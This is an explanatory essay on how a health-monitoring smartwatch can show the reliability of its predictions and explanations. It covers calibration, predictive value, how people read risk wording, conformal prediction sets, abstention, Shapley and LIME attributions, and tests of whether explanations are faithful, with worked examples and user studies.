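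When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is wrong, so their disagreement rate can't exceed the sum of their error rates. It reaches this limit only if they are never wrong about the same case. Researchers in one study trained two models to recognise fake hotel reviews, one 87% accurate and the other 79%, so the two could have disagreed on up to 34% of reviews. They disagreed on 10%. Agreement is less informative, since both models may be wrong.

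People can nevertheless find agreement persuasive. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people without professional experience whether used cars were overpriced. Everyone saw an AI's overall verdict, and half also saw separate verdicts based on the photos and the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed.

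When the separate verdicts agreed, showing them made people more likely to follow correct advice (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but less likely to reject wrong advice (25.0%, down from 37.5%). When the verdicts conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing. All of the verdicts came from the same language model, so they could share errors. A watch has a similar weakness if its general and personal models both use one pulse sensor, because a loose strap could cause errors in both.

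In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) found a different pattern when people judged whether film reviews were positive. A second opinion that agreed with the AI did not make people follow the AI more, but one that disagreed made them follow it less, whether the AI was right or wrong. They accepted fewer of its mistakes but also rejected more of its correct answers, so their decisions did not reliably improve. The results may differ because Mishra and colleagues showed people parts of one system, whereas these participants saw what looked like a separate adviser.

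In their second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues attributed the second opinions either to another AI or to another crowd worker. The stated source made no significant difference, but all the opinions came from crowd workers, so the experiment tested only the label. None of the experiments described here tested whether people judge a prediction better when they know which model and version made it, and none involved a health monitor.

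A second model's reasons may help more than its answer alone. Reingold and colleagues had 178 people judge 20 hotel reviews. Some saw only the main model's reasons, while others also saw another model's reasons for the opposite answer. The second group accepted fewer wrong predictions, and their accuracy was not significantly lower. But the researchers chose reviews on which the models disagreed, and the main model was right about only 12 of the 20, so people lost little accuracy by doubting it. The same doubt could do more harm with a model that is right more often.

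Showing people predictions from more models does not necessarily help them. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AI models on tasks such as predicting a stranger's income. People were more accurate with three models than with one, but five brought no further gain. When the models all agreed, people followed wrong advice too readily. They did so less when a single model dissented, but wide disagreement confused them.

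A watch should therefore not present agreement between its models as confirmation, especially if they share a sensor. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate results only when they conflict and explaining what the conflict means for reliability, though they have not tested this. Developers would first need to check that their system is wrong more often when its models disagree. If it is, a conflict would be another reason to show both labels for the bicycle ride. For the rhythm alert, the watch could display "Two checks of your pulse gave different answers, so this result is less certain. Save the recording for your doctor." The advice about chest pain and fainting should stay the same, because a user who sees the models disagree may dismiss a correct alert.

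## How probable the prediction is and what else it could be

The model's score in the record behind the rhythm alert is 0.80, and the second level of the explanation presents this as an 80% chance of an irregular rhythm. That is justified only if the score is calibrated. The user may also want to know how often alerts like hers are correct. The score, the probability of an irregular rhythm and the proportion of correct alerts all lie between 0 and 1, but they can differ widely for the same alert.

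### From a score to a probability

The last layer of a neural network produces a number for each possible answer. A formula called softmax then rescales these numbers to be positive and add up to 1. The results look like probabilities, but *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rescaling does not make them match how often each answer is right. Scarce or biased training data can make the scores unreliable.

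Developers check calibration with recordings that the model has not seen and whose true answers they know. They group the predictions by score and compare each group's average score with the share of its predictions that came true. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

*ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |oₖ − pₖ|*

Here *nₖ* is the number of predictions in group *k*, *N* is the total number of predictions, *oₖ* is the share of predictions in group *k* that came true, and *pₖ* is their average stated probability.

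Suppose developers test a rhythm model on 1,000 nights. On 900 of them, the average score is 0.02 and 2% of the nights are irregular, so the gap is zero. On the other 100, the average score is 0.80 but only 60% are irregular, a gap of 0.20. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02, which looks excellent. But users get alerts only on the high-scoring nights, when the stated chance is 20 points too high. A low ECE limits what people lose on average by taking the probabilities at face value, as Hullman and colleagues explain, but developers also need to check the gap among the scores that trigger alerts.

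Temperature scaling is a common method of recalibration. Developers divide the numbers from the model's last layer by a constant, the temperature, before applying softmax. They choose the temperature that best fits a separate set of recordings. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident. With two possible answers and a temperature of 2, a score of 0.80 becomes 0.67. In the example above, this would make the high scores more accurate but the low ones less so, changing an accurate 0.02 to 0.125. Temperature scaling therefore suits a model that is overconfident across the whole range. Developers also have to adjust the alert threshold to match the new scores. If it stayed at 0.70, a night that now scores 0.67 would no longer trigger an alert, although the evidence is the same.

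A well-calibrated model can still be uninformative. If 2% of nights are irregular, a model that gives every night a 2% chance of being irregular is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the irregular ones.

### The chance that an alert is true

Some detectors output only yes or no, so they have no probability to show. Their users need the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are true. It depends on both how common the condition is and how good the detector is.

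Take a detector with a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags 95 of every 100 people who have the condition. Its specificity is 99%, so it stays silent for 99 of every 100 people who don't have it. Suppose 10,000 people use it and 1% of them, or 100 people, have the condition. The detector flags 95 of these 100. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 healthy users. Of the 194 people who get an alert, 95 have the condition, which is about 49%. As a formula:

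*predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))*

Among 10,000 users from a higher-risk group, in which 10% have the condition, the detector flags 950 of the 1,000 who have it and 90 of the 9,000 who don't, so about 91% of the alerts are true. In a group where only one person in 1,000 has the condition, the figure falls to about 9%. Users in both groups see the same alert. The invented watch has no information about its user's medical history, so it can't determine which figure applies to her unless it prompts her to enter it.

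The same effect helps to explain why 84% of the notifications checked in the Apple Heart Study matched a patch recording from the same moment. The people wearing patches had already received a notification, so atrial fibrillation was probably more common among them than among participants overall. The share of true alerts could be lower among first notifications.

A calibrated score can also mislead when the base rate among users differs from the rate in the calibration data. Suppose developers calibrate Night Rhythm on a collection in which half the nights are irregular, and a score of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1, is correct there. Among users for whom only 1% of nights are irregular, the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 99, or a chance of about 4%. This assumes that irregular nights look alike in both groups, and that regular nights do too. Developers often collect extra examples of a rare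 condition to help the model learn it, so they then have to correct the probabilities for the real rate.

A watch also repeats its test, so the chance of a false alert grows over time. If a detector raises a false alarm on 1% of nights, and its errors are independent, a healthy user has about a 97% chance of at least one false alert in a year. In the 1% group, a second alert would raise the chance that the user has the condition from 49% to about 99% if the two alerts were independent. But the same harmless extra heartbeats could cause both alerts, and then the second adds very little evidence.

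Lay users should not have to do any of this arithmetic, since the app can do it and show them the result. In *Do Different Mental Models Influence Cybersecurity Behavior?*, only about 15% of participants correctly answered a similar problem about internet security, whether it used percentages or counts. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a randomised trial in medical education, found that counts of people were suitable for a single test but odds were clearer for a series of tests.

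### How people read a chance

The first line of the invented alert reads "Possible irregular heart rhythm", which expresses the probability as a word. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, people in Scotland assigned numbers to such words. On average, they took "possible" to mean 35%, "likely" 59% and "very likely" 79%, but individual answers covered almost the whole scale. If people interpret these words similarly in health alerts, "possible" is a poor description of an 80% chance, and "very likely" would still mean different things to different readers.

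Describing risks in words can also mislead people about medicines. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a systematic review, describes a study of 120 patients taking statins. On average, they estimated the chance of a side effect at 34.2% when it was described as "common" and 8.1% when they saw the equivalent number. For a "rare" side effect, the estimates were 18.0% and 2.1%. Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues' earlier review of ten randomised trials, *Words or numbers?* (2014), also found that commonly used verbal labels led people to overestimate the risk of side effects.

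The size of the error depends on the true number. *Association between Risk Communication Format and Perceived Risk of Adverse Events* reports an experiment in which 939 US adults read about side effects of COVID-19 vaccination in either words or numbers. These were their average estimates:

| "Common" side effect | Estimate from words | Estimate from numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 41.4% | 15.4% |
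| Headache | 45.4% | 40.9% |
| Fatigue | 49.6% | 45.3% |

People who read the word "common" gave similar estimates for all three, so they missed that fever was much less likely than the other two. A watch that labels every alert "possible" would hide differences in probability in the same way.

Adding a number to a verbal description of risk is a simple way to help people estimate the risk more accurately. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, people who read words alone gave higher and less accurate estimates than those who read words with numbers, especially when the risk was low.

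Researchers disagree more about which kind of number to use. Many recommend natural frequencies, which are counts such as "8 out of 100 people like you". *Beyond Fracture Probability*, an article on communicating the risk of broken bones, describes them as consistently easier to understand than percentages. The best recent review does not support such confidence. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, graded the evidence from 99 articles on how lay people identify, remember, compare and calculate with single health probabilities. They judged most of it weak or insufficient. For identifying and remembering a number, one study slightly favoured frequencies, another favoured percentages and a third found no difference. (Ancker and colleagues reserve the term "natural frequencies" for sets of counts about the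 same group of people, such as the 95 true and 99 false alerts above.)

A few findings about presenting risk are firmer. An icon array is a grid, often of 100 symbols, in which colour marks the affected people. People remembered a risk better when the symbols were human figures than when they were blocks. One large study found that people remembered whole-number percentages best and did worse with each added decimal place, so a watch should show 80% rather than 80.3%. Rates that people have to compare should have the same denominator.

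Icon arrays did well in two other studies. In *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*, a randomised survey, an array of 100 human figures was the most popular graphic and the one participants most often read correctly. In *Too Worried to Judge*, people found icons easier than written frequencies in scenarios about breast cancer and high blood pressure. A watch face is too small for 100 legible figures, but the phone app could show them. Animating them has less support, since a commentary on the same review by Ancker and colleagues is titled *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*.

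In the focus groups of *Option talk and risk communication with people with limited health literacy*, people with limited health literacy did not find it useful to compare a risk with an everyday one, such as being hit by a car. Some family doctors said they made such comparisons, but experts worried that these could belittle a patient's fears.

Whatever the format, a number needs to say what it counts. A risk figure without a time span, a fault in one diabetes-risk interface, leaves the user to guess whether it covers a year or a lifetime. The second level of the rhythm alert could say:

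> Of 100 people who get a result like yours, about 80 had an irregular rhythm that night and 20 did not.

This sentence includes the group, the period and the 20 people for whom the result was wrong. It is true only if the maker has checked it on people like the user.

### A list, a set or no answer

The watch that logged the bicycle ride as a walk could show the alternatives most simply in a ranked list: "Walking 50%, cycling 40%, something else 10%." But every number on the list has to be calibrated, not just the first, and Hullman and colleagues note that the data needed for this can grow exponentially with the number of labels. A watch that recognises 30 activities may have too few recordings of the unusual ones.

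A prediction set avoids this problem by dropping the numbers. It might read "Walking or cycling", and its length shows the uncertainty, since a hard case gives a longer list. Conformal prediction is a family of methods for building such sets so that they contain the true answer at a rate the developers choose. The split version works with any model. Suppose the maker of the watch wants sets that contain the true activity at least 80% of the time:

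1. The developers train the model, then take other recordings whose true labels they know. This example uses nine, though a real system would need far more.
2. For each recording, they subtract the probability that the model gave to the true label from 1. If the model gave cycling only 0.35 for a real ride, the result is 0.65. High results mean that the model did badly.
3. They sort the nine results. Suppose these are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.80.
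4. They multiply the chosen rate by the number of recordings plus one, and round up. Here 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the eighth result, 0.65, becomes the cut-off.
5. For a new activity, the watch subtracts each label's probability from 1 and keeps every label whose result is no higher than the cut-off.

For the bicycle ride, walking has a score of 0.5, cycling 0.6 and everything else 0.9. The first two scores are below 0.65, so the set is "walking or cycling". If the model had given walking a probability of 0.9, the set would contain only walking. If it had given the three labels probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, no score would be below 0.65 and the set would be empty.

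The method works because the new activity is, as far as anyone can tell, another recording of the same kind. When the result for its true label is ranked with the other nine, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places. It therefore has at least an 8 in 10 chance of being no higher than the eighth of those nine. A maker who wanted 95% would need the tenth result (0.95 × 10 = 9.5, rounded up), but there are only nine. The method then keeps every label, so the true one is always included but the user can't rule any out.

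### What the guarantee covers

The 80% is an average over many activities and many possible sets of calibration recordings. Suppose 80% of activities are walks and the rest are rides, and the prediction sets contain the right answer for 90% of walks but only 40% of rides. The average is still 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%, but someone who records only rides would get sets that omit the right answer 60% of the time.

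For the same reason, "walking or cycling" doesn't mean there is an 80% chance that this particular activity was one of the two. Even specialists describe prediction sets this way. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025), for example, explains a 95% set containing diseases B and D as a 95% probability that the disease is one of them. Hullman and colleagues warn against such readings and note that some applied papers have even called these sets "personalized". They compare this to the common mistake of thinking a particular 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value.

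The guarantee also assumes that new data resemble the calibration data. It may fail if the maker collected that data in summer and the cyclist now wears the watch over a thick sleeve. Developers can require the chosen rate within each group, such as walks and rides, but they then need enough recordings for every group.

An accurate note beside the set might therefore read: "In our tests, lists like this included the right activity about 8 times in 10. They were less reliable for cycling."

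### Whether alternatives help people decide

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested prediction sets with 450 people on three tasks that needed no special training. Participants named objects in photos shown for about a fifth of a second, identified emotions in online comments, or sorted names by type. On each task, 50 people had no help from the model, 50 saw its three most likely answers, and 50 saw a prediction set. The researchers matched the lists and sets to contain the right answer about equally often, and told participants how often that was.

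People shown prediction sets were more accurate on all three tasks than people shown three answers. For emotions, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people shown three answers. The effects were medium-sized. The sets were shorter than three answers on average and showed when the model was unsure. They helped most when they contained a single label, but did not consistently save time. On two of the tasks, including emotions, the model's first choice was still more accurate than the people using its predictions.

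The results were less favourable in a harder setting. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, asked 600 people to label 16 photos each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Overall accuracy was 41% without AI, 63% with the model's first choice, 64% with its top ten and 66% with a prediction set. These averages hide large differences between photos. On easy photos that the researchers had distorted, people did best with the first choice alone (89.6%) and worst with a prediction set (79.5%). On hard distorted photos the order changed:

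| What participants saw | Accuracy when sets averaged 30 labels | Accuracy when sets averaged 91 labels |
|---|---|---|
| No predictions | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| Model's first choice | 16.9% | 40.9% |
| Model's top ten | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| Prediction set | 45.1% | 51.1% |

The probabilities may explain part of the difference between displays, since they appeared beside the first choice and the top ten but not in the prediction sets. A watch that recognizes a dozen activities is also closer to Cresswell and colleagues' tasks, which had 10 or 20 labels, and its user would never have to read through 91. The watch could show a short set, with a probability beside each label if the probabilities are calibrated.

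None of these tasks involved a person's own body or memory. Hullman and colleagues point out that a probability can be correct given the model's data and still be a poor guide for someone who knows more than the model. The cyclist knows how she travelled, so she should ignore the 50% for walking. *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) tested a system that tries to account for the person's knowledge, in an experiment where 293 people predicted strangers' incomes. The system estimated how likely each person was to be right on each case, and combined this with the AI's confidence to encourage or discourage reliance on the AI. People relied on the AI more appropriately than when the system used only the AI's confidence, especially when the AI was wrong.

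Some evidence supports going further and making people choose from the set. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) found in a study of 2,751 people that this led to better performance than letting them choose freely. But if the set misses the true answer, a person who would have been right alone is forced to be wrong. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call this harm and propose a way to limit how often it happens, with some loss of accuracy. The restriction makes little sense for activity labels, because the user knows which activity she was doing. The watch can put "walking" and "cycling" at the top of the correction menu, but it should let her pick any other activity.

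### When the watch should give no answer

A system may abstain, or decline to predict, when the signal is poor or when the prediction set is empty or too long to be useful. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people without predictions did about as well on the hardest photos as those with 91-label sets, and clearly better than those who saw the model's first choice or its top ten. The researchers suggest withholding predictions in such cases.

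For health monitoring, the wording of an abstention matters as much as the decision to abstain. If the watch shows nothing, a user may take it as a sign that her heart was normal. The message should say that no check took place and what she can do about it:

> There was not enough good data to check your heart rhythm last night. This does not mean that your rhythm was normal. Tightening the strap before you sleep may help.

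Abstaining also makes a model look better than it is unless the maker counts the cases missed as a result. Suppose 100 users have an irregular rhythm one night, and the watch abstains for 30 of them. If it detects 95% of the other 70, it finds about 67 of the 100. An advertised sensitivity of 95% would apply only to nights with a good signal. People whose signal is often poor, perhaps because of how the sensor works on their skin, would get fewer answers and more missed episodes.

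### Whether probabilities confuse or alarm people

Leaving out the number doesn't stop lay users from misjudging how probable a prediction is, because they then form their own estimate from a word such as "common", and these estimates are often much too high. The poor results on the internet-security problem give designers some reason to worry that lay users will misunderstand numbers, but that problem asked people to calculate a probability, which is harder than reading one the app has already calculated.

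A clear number can still frighten people, and giving the risk as a frequency (a count of people), as many experts recommend, may frighten them slightly more. In *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, participants read four descriptions of medicines. In three of them, side effects felt more likely when the risk was given as a frequency than as a percentage. Participants also rated their own risk as significantly higher than the figure they had just read, though for two of the medicines the answer scale was too coarse to record such small risks.

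How concerned a person should be about an alert depends on how likely it is to be true. If the chance is 9%, they have less to fear than the word "possible" may suggest, but at 91% they have good reason to act. In *Too Worried to Judge*, icons made the information easier to understand without a clear effect on worry, so making a display easier to understand does not necessarily make it more frightening.

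The watch can also show the advice separately from the probability. A user who reads "49%" may treat her alert as a coin toss and ignore it, although a 49% chance of a heart rhythm disorder is well worth a visit to the doctor. The advice should state what to do about a risk of that size, and the emergency instructions should stay the same. The probability can then stay on the second level for users who want it, as long as the wording on the first level matches it.

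### Checking the numbers on the people who use the watch

All of these displays depend on calibration data from people like the users. Recordings from a heart clinic are unsuitable for calibrating a general-purpose watch, because irregular rhythms are far more common among the clinic's patients. The maker also has to repeat the calibration check after every model update, and whenever the sensor, the users or their habits change.

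Each repeated check needs correct answers to compare with the model's predictions. For activities, users' corrections supply some of these answers, but people correct only the mistakes they notice. If the maker counts every uncorrected label as right, it will overestimate the model's accuracy. The watch could instead ask the user about a random sample of activities, including those the model labelled with high probability. Developers can also use versions of conformal prediction that adjust the cut-off in response to observed errors. Users can't supply the correct answer for heart rhythm, so the maker needs electrical recordings of the heart from the same nights.

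Checking by subgroup takes much more data. To estimate the share of true alerts to within about 5 percentage points when it is near 80%, a maker needs roughly 250 alerts that have been confirmed as true or false. Eight groups, divided by age and skin tone for example, would require about 2,000. The Apple Heart Study produced barely that many notifications, and only some of the people who received them returned usable patch data. Even a very large study may therefore be too small to calibrate alerts for each group. Where the maker lacks the data, the watch should display a note next to the number, such as "We have not yet checked this figure for people over 80."

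## Giving the reasons for a prediction, and checking that they are the real ones

Even a well-calibrated 80% doesn't explain why the woman's watch sent this alert. The second level of her explanation gives a reason: the time between her heartbeats varied without a steady pattern. But a designer could have copied that sentence from a medical textbook, or a language model could have made it up. It would look just as convincing if her arm movement had triggered the alert instead. The reason helps her question the alert only if it is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what the model computed.

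An interpretable model directly shows the real reasons for its predictions. A post hoc method only estimates which inputs mattered, so developers have to test whether the estimate is right.

### Models that a person can follow

A short rule list is the easiest model to follow. For the rhythm alert, it might read, "If less than 20 minutes of the signal is clear, give no result. Otherwise, if the beats are uneven for at least 10 minutes, send an alert." The reason for an alert is then the rule that triggered it.

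A scoring table lets several pieces of evidence count together. In this invented one, the watch sends an alert at 4 points or more:

| What the watch found | Points |
|---|---|
| Uneven beats for at least 10 minutes | 3 |
| No steady pattern in the gaps between beats | 2 |
| Beats more uneven than on the last seven nights | 1 |
| Arm moving during the uneven beats | −2 |

The woman lay still, so her night scores 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. She can see that the comparison with earlier nights made no difference, because she would have reached 4 points without it.

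An additive model replaces the fixed points with a curve for each input. Small variations in the time between heartbeats might add nothing, while larger ones add more and more. The model sums the values from all the curves, so the app can report exactly how much each input contributed to the total. If the model then converts the total into a probability, the app can't express each contribution as a fixed number of percentage points, because the same contribution changes the probability much more near 50% than near 99%.

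All of these models need inputs that mean something to a person, but the software that turns the pulse signal into such inputs may itself be too complex to follow. The models also need to be short, since a person can check a table with four rows but not one with 400.

### Working out the reasons afterwards

A neural network has no table to display, so developers often use feature attribution, which scores how much each input pushed the prediction up or down. Many of these methods are based on the Shapley value, which is used in game theory to divide a team's winnings among the players according to what each contributed. Here the inputs are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the score for this night and the score for a baseline night.

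Suppose that Night Rhythm used only two inputs, the variation in the gaps between beats and the lack of a steady pattern. The developers take one of the woman's usual nights as the baseline and run the model on all four combinations:

| Gap variation | Pattern | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | 0.10 |
| This night's | Usual | 0.30 |
| Usual | This night's | 0.20 |
| This night's | This night's | 0.80 |

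Changing the gap variation first adds 0.20 to the score, while changing it after the pattern adds 0.60. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.40. The pattern adds 0.10 if changed first and 0.50 if changed second, so its Shapley value is 0.30. The two values add up to 0.70, the difference between this night's score of 0.80 and the usual 0.10.

With more inputs, the method averages over every order in which they could change:

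*φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]*

Here *φᵢ* is the Shapley value of input *i*, and *n* is the number of inputs. The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, and *|S|* is its size. *v(S)* is the model's score when the inputs in *S* have this night's values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the inputs in *S* change before *i*, which is always one half when there are two inputs.

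The number of combinations doubles with each input, so 15 inputs need 32,768 runs of the model. SHAP, a popular tool, can estimate the values from a sample of combinations. LIME, another common tool, makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the model on each and fits a simple model to the results. The weights in the simple model serve as the reasons.

### What a Shapley value does not show

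A Shapley value describes the model's behaviour and doesn't identify what caused the uneven beats. Gap variation would still have received 0.40 if a loose strap had caused them. The value also depends on the baseline. Gap variation might receive almost nothing for the same recording if the baseline were a usual night for someone whose beats are always uneven.

The value also doesn't show how much the score would change if one input changed. With her usual gap variation, the woman's score would have fallen by 0.60, to 0.20, rather than by 0.40. A simpler method called Occlusion-1 measures this fall directly by resetting one input to its baseline and leaving the others alone. It gives 0.60 for the gaps and 0.50 for the pattern. These add up to 1.10, more than the score itself, because each input's effect depends largely on the other.

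The same thing happens with a real risk calculator. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) applied both methods to QCancer, a regression model that estimates a person's risk of cancer. One of their fictitious patients was a 65-year-old smoker who had trouble swallowing, and QCancer put her risk of cancer of the stomach or gullet at 31.9%. Occlusion-1 attributed 30.8 percentage points to the trouble swallowing, 28.7 to her age and 22.1 to indigestion. All six factors listed added up to about 108 points, more than three times her risk, so a patient who read these numbers as parts of her risk would misunderstand them.

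She could also mistake the reasons for advice. The explanation listed her loss of appetite as adding 11.3 points to her risk, but eating more would not remove a tumour. It also listed her body mass index of 30.6 as lowering her risk by 2.2 points compared with an index of 25, but that is no reason to stay overweight. Users need a counterfactual explanation to find out what change would alter the prediction and whether they could make it.

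### From sensor readings to named events

QCancer's inputs at least have names that a patient recognises, whereas the inputs to a network that works directly on the pulse signal are raw sensor readings. If the sensor takes 50 readings a second, a 37-minute recording contains 111,000 of them. The app could colour each reading by its importance, but a lay user would learn very little from the result.

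Das, Nishimura and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Activity Recognition for Smart Home Systems*, turned this kind of output into sentences. They used recordings from a home with 33 sensors that detected movement, open doors and temperature. A neural network took half an hour of data and predicted what the resident was doing. To explain a prediction, their software went through these steps:

1. It recorded the state of every sensor in each of the 30 minutes, and replaced numerical readings with words such as "door open".
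2. An attribution method scored each sensor in each minute, 990 scores in all.
3. The software kept the three highest-ranked results.
4. It looked up where those sensors were and put the location, state and time into a sentence template.

One explanation was that the activity was "leaving home" because the front door was open at 14:01 and there was movement near it. Das and colleagues noticed that LIME often picked the same sensor for several minutes in a row, so they wrote an extension, LIME+, that merges neighbouring minutes and reports how long the event lasted.

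A watch could treat the pulse signal similarly. If the highest attribution scores cluster between 03:10 and 03:14, the software can measure the gaps between beats in those minutes and find them uneven. The app then shows "uneven beats between 03:10 and 03:14", which the woman can understand and her doctor can look up in the recording.

The attribution shows that the model reacted to those four minutes, but not that it reacted to the uneven gaps. It might have reacted to the shape of the pulse waves, which a loose strap can distort. Developers therefore have to test whether an explanation names the right feature, as well as whether it points to the right part of the recording.

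### What people preferred and what they understood

Rago and colleagues tested their explanations of QCancer on 94 members of the public and, separately, on 69 medical students. Everyone read about four fictitious patients. Two came with a chart of SHAP values, and two came with Occlusion-1 results, either in a chart or as text. Participants rated how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it, from 0 to 10. These are the averages for the public:

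| Explanation | Rated understanding | Rated trust |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 5.62 | 4.82 |
| Occlusion-1 chart | 5.49 | 5.06 |
| Occlusion-1 text | 6.55 | 5.41 |

The simpler method didn't seem any clearer to the public when shown as a chart, so the gain in rated understanding probably came from the text. The researchers did not test SHAP as text because they could not put it into plain words without misrepresenting it.

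Participants also took a direct test of understanding, choosing from four definitions of what the percentages in the explanation meant. Members of the public did about as well as chance for both methods, and the medical students beat chance only for Occlusion-1. Yet most people could pick out the most important factor, because they could see which number was biggest even if they didn't know what it measured. Among the public, 72% picked it out for at least three of their four patients.

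In the smart-home study, 144 participants imagined caring remotely for Pat, an older person with dementia. For each activity they saw five statements. One only repeated the label, such as "The activity is 'bathing'", and the others gave reasons from LIME, LIME+, SHAP or Anchors, a method that looks for an if-then rule. People preferred a statement with reasons for 84.3% of the activities. Choosing at random would have produced 80%, because four of the five statements gave reasons, but Das and colleagues call the result a strong preference.

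The ratings are better evidence that people wanted a reason. Participants thought the label was better justified with any of the four kinds of explanation than without one. SHAP and Anchors also increased their confidence that the home could track Pat accurately. But participants were less likely to believe that the home had identified the activity correctly when they saw a LIME or LIME+ explanation than when they saw only the label. One LIME explanation justified "cooking" partly by the temperature near the bathroom.

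Every label in this part of the study was correct, so people who doubted one were mistaken. But the extra confidence wasn't clearly justified, because in the researchers' own tests the network recognised only 38% of meals and an average of 67% across all activities. A relative who relied on it to check that Pat was eating would miss most of the meals. The study could not show whether explanations help people notice such errors, because it included no wrong labels.

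Explanations made less difference in a study of symptom checkers, apps that suggest what illness a person may have. In *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker Apps*, Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021) showed 750 healthy people a three-minute video in which a chatbot diagnosed either migraine or temporal arteritis, a rare disease that can cause pain in the temples, scalp and jaw. The chatbot then listed the symptoms that had counted most, said that 8,217 people with the same symptoms had received this diagnosis, said what would have changed its diagnosis, or gave no reason.

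The type of explanation had no significant effect on trust for either disease (P = 0.65 for migraine and 0.09 for temporal arteritis). Woodcock and colleagues treat the second result as marginal evidence of an effect, but the evidence is weak. Participants' comments may be more useful to designers. Of the 195 people who left one, 59 feared the chatbot had missed a more serious disease. The researchers suggest that a symptom checker should tell people it has considered the other diseases they have in mind. The rhythm alert could similarly include a note that the watch can't check for a heart attack.

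A medical adviser, not a model, chose the symptoms given as reasons in those videos, and the 8,217 earlier patients were the same for both diseases. The experiment therefore compared ways of wording a reason. Participants' trust was about the same whether they were given an invented reason or none.

In *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users*, Szymanski, Conati and colleagues (2023) compared text and picture explanations in an app for people with chronic pain. When users recorded a flare-up, the app used rules written by experts to suggest an exercise or something to read. The picture highlighted which of the user's answers had led to the suggestion, while the text explained the connection. The 262 participants first saw one explanation alone and then both together. About 74% of those who had started with text preferred the combination, as did 84%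 of those who had started with the picture. Some people took the picture for a summary of their answers rather than an explanation.

Despite this preference, participants rated the combination higher only for usefulness, not for trust, transparency, persuasiveness or satisfaction. They also always saw the combination second, so some may have liked it because they already knew the app. Szymanski and colleagues did not measure understanding, but they cite their earlier finding that lay users can prefer an explanation even when they unknowingly do worse with it.

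Of these four studies, only the cancer-risk study tested understanding, and the public did poorly. There is fair evidence that people like a short text and that a picture can add to it. Designers still have to test understanding with questions that have a right answer, such as "Would this number change if your strap were loose?"

### Testing whether a reason is faithful

None of the four studies tested faithfulness either. Das and colleagues report that 92% of their SHAP explanations were "accurate", but they counted an explanation as accurate if at least one of the sensors it named was in a sensible place for the activity, such as in or near the bathroom for bathing. They acknowledge that this does not show whether an explanation captures how the network works.

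The measure could penalise a faithful explanation. One explanation marked as inaccurate attributed "sleep" to low temperatures near the kitchen and bathroom. If the network had learned that the home was cool at night, this was the real reason, and knowing it would have been useful because the network might then fail in summer. An explanation that named the bedroom would have sounded better but hidden this problem.

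To test faithfulness, developers change the input that the explanation names and see whether the prediction moves. For "uneven beats between 03:10 and 03:14", they could do the following:

1. Run Night Rhythm 4.2 on the saved recording and confirm that it gives 0.80.
2. Replace those four minutes with steady beats from another part of the night and run the model again.
3. Put the original minutes back, replace four others that the explanation did not name, and run it a third time.
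4. Compare the changes, and repeat the test on many other nights.

If the score falls to 0.45 in step 2 but only to 0.78 in step 3, the model depended on the minutes that the explanation named. If both replacements have the same effect, the explanation is no better than pointing to a random part of the night. To test the name "uneven beats", developers can even out the gaps between beats while keeping the shape of each pulse wave, and the score should still fall.

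Replacing part of a recording to test whether the model relied on it can mislead in two ways. First, the join between two pieces of recording may look unlike anything the model has seen before, which alone may change the score. Comparing the result with the effect of replacing other minutes helps, because those replacements have joins too. Second, the recording may contain two uneven stretches, either of which is enough to trigger the alert. Replacing only one then changes the score very little, although the model used both, so developers also need to replace them together.

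Two nearly identical nights should also get nearly identical reasons. To test this, developers can make copies of a recording, shift each by a second or add a little noise, and check that the score stays close to 0.80. They then count how many copies keep the same main reason. If the score hardly moves but the reason changes from uneven beats to arm movement, the woman has no basis for choosing between the two reasons. If the score changes a lot, a new reason may be correct.

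SHAP and LIME may rank the inputs differently when run twice on the same recording, because they often use random samples. Developers can make the method draw the same sample every time, but this makes the ranking repeatable without making it more accurate. Larger samples reduce the sampling error but take more computing time.

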